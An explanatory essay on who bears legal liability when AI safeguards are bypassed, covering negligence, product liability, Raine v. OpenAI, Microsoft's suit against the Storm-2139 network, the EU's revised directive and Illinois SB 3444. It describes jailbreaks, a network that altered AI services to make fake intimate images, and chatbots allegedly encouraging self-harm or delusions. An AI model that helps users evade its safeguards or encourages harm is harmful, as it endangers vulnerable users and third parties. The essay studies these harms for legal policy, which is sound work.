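Regulators mostly tell developers what to do before anyone is hurt, but a court may have to decide who pays afterward. At least four parties may have contributed to the harm: the user who bypassed the safeguard, the person who published the technique, the model's developer, and the company that built a product on the model (often called the deployer). More than one of them can be responsible for the same harm.

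### Four parties and two cases

How much blame each party deserves depends largely on what it could foresee, what it could have prevented and what it gained.

| Party | Could foresee | Could prevent | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually the exact purpose | The whole harm, by stopping | Whatever the answer was for |
| Publisher of the technique | That strangers would copy it, but not who or why | A good deal before posting, almost nothing afterwards | Credit, attention, sometimes money |
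| Developer | That some people would get past its safeguards, but rarely which ones | Much of it, through repairs, monitoring and account bans | Revenue from the model |
| Deployer | Who its customers are and what they tend to ask | Access to risky tools and data, but not the model's training | A product it could not have built alone |

Suppose a criminal copies a jailbreak from a forum, uses it on a software company's coding assistant and gets an exploit that shuts down a clinic. The criminal intended the harm and deserves most of the blame. The forum poster's share depends on whether they published a ready-made prompt or only a general warning. If the technique was new and the model's developer blocked it within a day of learning about it, the developer did little wrong. If the developer had left a report of it unread for three months, it let a preventable attack happen. The software company,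 which deployed the model, would share the blame if it had switched off a filter to save money.

The developer's share of responsibility also depends on how much the model added to what the attacker could do with other tools. If a free scanner would have produced the same exploit, fixing the model would not have protected the clinic.

Suppose a distressed teenager gets past a safeguard in a homework app and is harmed by the conversation that follows, so that the user is also the victim. In the clinic case the bypass shows intent, but a teenager in crisis may not be making a free choice, and the safeguard exists to protect people in that state. Similarly, the maker of a child-resistant medicine cap cannot excuse its failure by saying that a child tried to open it. The deployer may be better placed than the developer to help if it knows that most of its users are children. An adult who hides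 a crisis from the model for weeks is a harder case, because the developer might be able to detect the crisis only by monitoring private conversations more closely.

A federal judge has recognised a similar distinction in a case that does not depend on a jailbreak. A man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and the two estates sued OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm.

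### Negligence and the bypass everyone expects

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the injury. In a well-known test of reasonable care, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Courts rarely do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors.

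Take some invented numbers. A known jailbreak has one chance in 1,000 of causing a $10 billion disaster this year, and a new classifier would halve that chance. The classifier would cost $3 million, including the work that users lose when it blocks harmless requests. Its expected benefit is

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $10 billion = $5 million,

so a careful developer would install it. If the worst outcome were a $100 million loss, the benefit would be only $50,000, and leaving the classifier out would be reasonable.

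Developers cannot easily claim that a bypass was unforeseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that their safeguards are imperfect, and they pay people to look for jailbreaks. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer can be responsible without having predicted the exact prompt. A criminal's deliberate act can relieve the developer of responsibility, but this is less likely when the precaution was needed to prevent that kind of crime.

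A developer is liable for a jailbreak if it failed to take precautions that were worth their cost. Foreseeing that jailbreaks would happen does not by itself make it liable, just as a bank that expects robberies is not negligent merely because one succeeds.

OpenAI is defending itself on related grounds in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one suit, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also argued in October that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information. These arguments would be stronger if the user had carefully disguised a request than if the company's own systems had flagged it.

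### Defective products and misuse

Under strict product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A design may be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the Raine case describe ChatGPT this way. In California, a design can also be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A product can be defective for lack of a warning as well.

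The maker may argue that the victim misused the product. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause. More ordinary misuse can reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's fault. A jailbreak that the developer expected is much closer to ordinary misuse.

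Terms of service don't much change who is responsible. Users who accept a rule against bypassing safeguards have agreed not to do it, but the rule also shows that the company expected some of them to try.

An American court must first decide whether a chatbot is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that California courts have not settled whether features of an online platform are products or parts of a service. Plaintiffs can avoid this question by suing for negligence. In March 2026, a jury in one such case found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

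George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes how Character.AI, a company that makes chatbot characters, argued that product liability does not cover services or ideas and that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims against the company to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in it. On that reasoning, a victim would do better to sue over the weak safeguard than over the answer it failed to block, because the safeguard is plainly part of the design.

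### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to support more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). OpenAI also relied on its terms, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures (Storyboard18). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had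 used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The claim that this use was unforeseeable looks weak. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content, so the company's monitoring detected the danger even if the teenager disguised it from the model. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

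OpenAI has a better argument on causation. It says Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that had begun years before he used it, and about asking people around him for help and not getting it. A jury could accept that and still find that ChatGPT made things worse, since an injury can have more than one cause. Selected passages from his chats cannot settle whether it did. OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

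The case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy also paused all twelve cases until the state assigned a judge to manage them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the proceeding was still open in mid-October, and that lawyers who had just filed several more suits expected them to join it. No ruling on the bypass defence had been reported by then.

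A deception claim may get around the defence that the user is to blame, because a bypass of the guardrails is evidence that the product was less safe than advertised. Bernard and Hendrix describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. The attorneys general also mention in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to circumvent.

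### Storm-2139 and the sale of access

Microsoft has sued people who sold ways around its safeguards. In December 2024 it filed a case in Virginia against ten unidentified people in a network it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members used customers' login credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, altered what the AI services would do, and resold access with instructions. Buyers used this access to make sexual images, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who modified and sold them; and users, who made the images.

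The court issued an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members then began blaming each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The seizure disrupted the business, though a seller abroad may be able to start again under another name.

The defendants' responsibility is unusually clear. They allegedly knew what customers wanted, taught them how to get it and took money for it. The stolen credentials also give Microsoft a conventional unauthorised-access claim, which it would not have against someone who only posted a prompt on a forum. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a researcher or hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak.

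Microsoft sued to protect itself, its customers and the public. The celebrities had no part in the case, and whether Microsoft owed them better safeguards is a separate question.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive will settle whether software is a product. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and its preamble names AI developers among the manufacturers who can be liable. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

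Under the changes, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for a defect that appears after release, including one caused by a missing security update. A developer that did not fix a known jailbreak would therefore have trouble defending itself by arguing that the model was safe at launch.

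In the clinic case, the criminal's involvement would not reduce what the developer of a defective model owed an injured patient. In the teenager's case, a court could reduce the damages if the victim was at fault. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the victim can generally claim from either the deployer or the model's developer.

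But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so the clinic could not use it to recover its lost income. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover a hobbyist's open-weight model. Someone who substantially modifies a product, perhaps by retraining a model to stop refusing requests, can become the responsible manufacturer if they put it back on the market. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information, and a European court would then face much the same problem as Judge Conway.

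Victims will find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

### When a jailbreak report becomes evidence

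A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer knew or should have known about the danger. The best proof might be an email describing the jailbreak three months before the attack, with a reply from the safety team. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers therefore have a "perverse incentive" to leave reports unacknowledged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jailbreak could cause $1 billion of harm. If the developer ignores reports, the chance of that harm is 2%, and victims have a 20% chance of winning in court. If it accepts reports and repairs what it can, the chance of harm falls to 1%, but its records raise the victims' chance of winning to 60%. Accepting reports halves the expected harm, from $20 million to $10 million, but raises the developer's expected damages from $4 million to $6 million. Each of the three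 proposed remedies changes this calculation.

| Legal rule | Expected damages if it ignores reports | Expected damages if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 2% × 20% × $1 billion = $4 million | 1% × 60% × $1 billion = $6 million |
| Courts cannot use good-faith records (victims win 20% of the time) | $4 million | 1% × 20% × $1 billion = $2 million |
| Liability for ignoring reports (victims win 80% of the time) | 2% × 80% × $1 billion = $16 million | $6 million |
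| Broad liability shield | Near zero | Near zero |

Protecting good-faith records from disclosure in lawsuits would reduce the legal risk developers face when they take jailbreak reports seriously. American law similarly lets hospitals share certain safety reports without having to give them to people who sue. However, this protection could deprive victims of their best evidence and let companies hide embarrassing documents by labeling them safety reports. A narrower rule would protect the discussion of a report but not the date it arrived or what the developer did next. The protection could also lapse if the developer took unreasonably long to act.

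Making developers liable for ignoring reports would pressure careless developers to act. A stalking victim's suit against OpenAI does not involve a jailbreak, but it illustrates the kind of conduct such a rule might cover. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint alleges that an automated system deactivated the alleged stalker's account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that OpenAI did not act on the victim's own notice of abuse.

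Developers receive many reports, and a rule that punished them for every one they missed, however trivial, might lead them to stop accepting reports. The rule would have to cover only serious, reproducible reports. It would also have to treat a developer without a reporting channel as if it had received them, because otherwise developers could lower their risk of being sued by making themselves hard to reach.

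### Illinois and the liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would limit developers' liability for the largest disasters. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the bill covers harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met the bill's requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. BillTrack50 adds that a developer could meet those requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

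There is a reasonable case for some limit on developers' liability, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt even a developer that had taken every sensible precaution. Tying the limit to published safety work would also give companies a reason to do that work.

But the shield would protect careless developers in the cases where carelessness could do the most damage. A developer that negligently left a weapons jailbreak open would owe nothing to the victims of a mass attack, yet might have to compensate the victim of a much smaller one. The word "recklessly" could also make the reporting problem worse. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it, so a developer that reads a report and delays acting on it could lose the shield, while one that never reads its reports might keep it.

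OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic lobbied against it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and a system for reporting incidents, and would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

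A cap on damages would be a better compromise than immunity. It would keep one disaster from bankrupting a careful company, but still make negligence expensive. Legislators could offer the cap only to developers that accept outside reports of jailbreaks and promptly fix the serious ones, so that publishing a safety plan would not be enough to qualify. Victims of the worst disasters would still need a public fund or compulsory insurance to cover losses above the cap.
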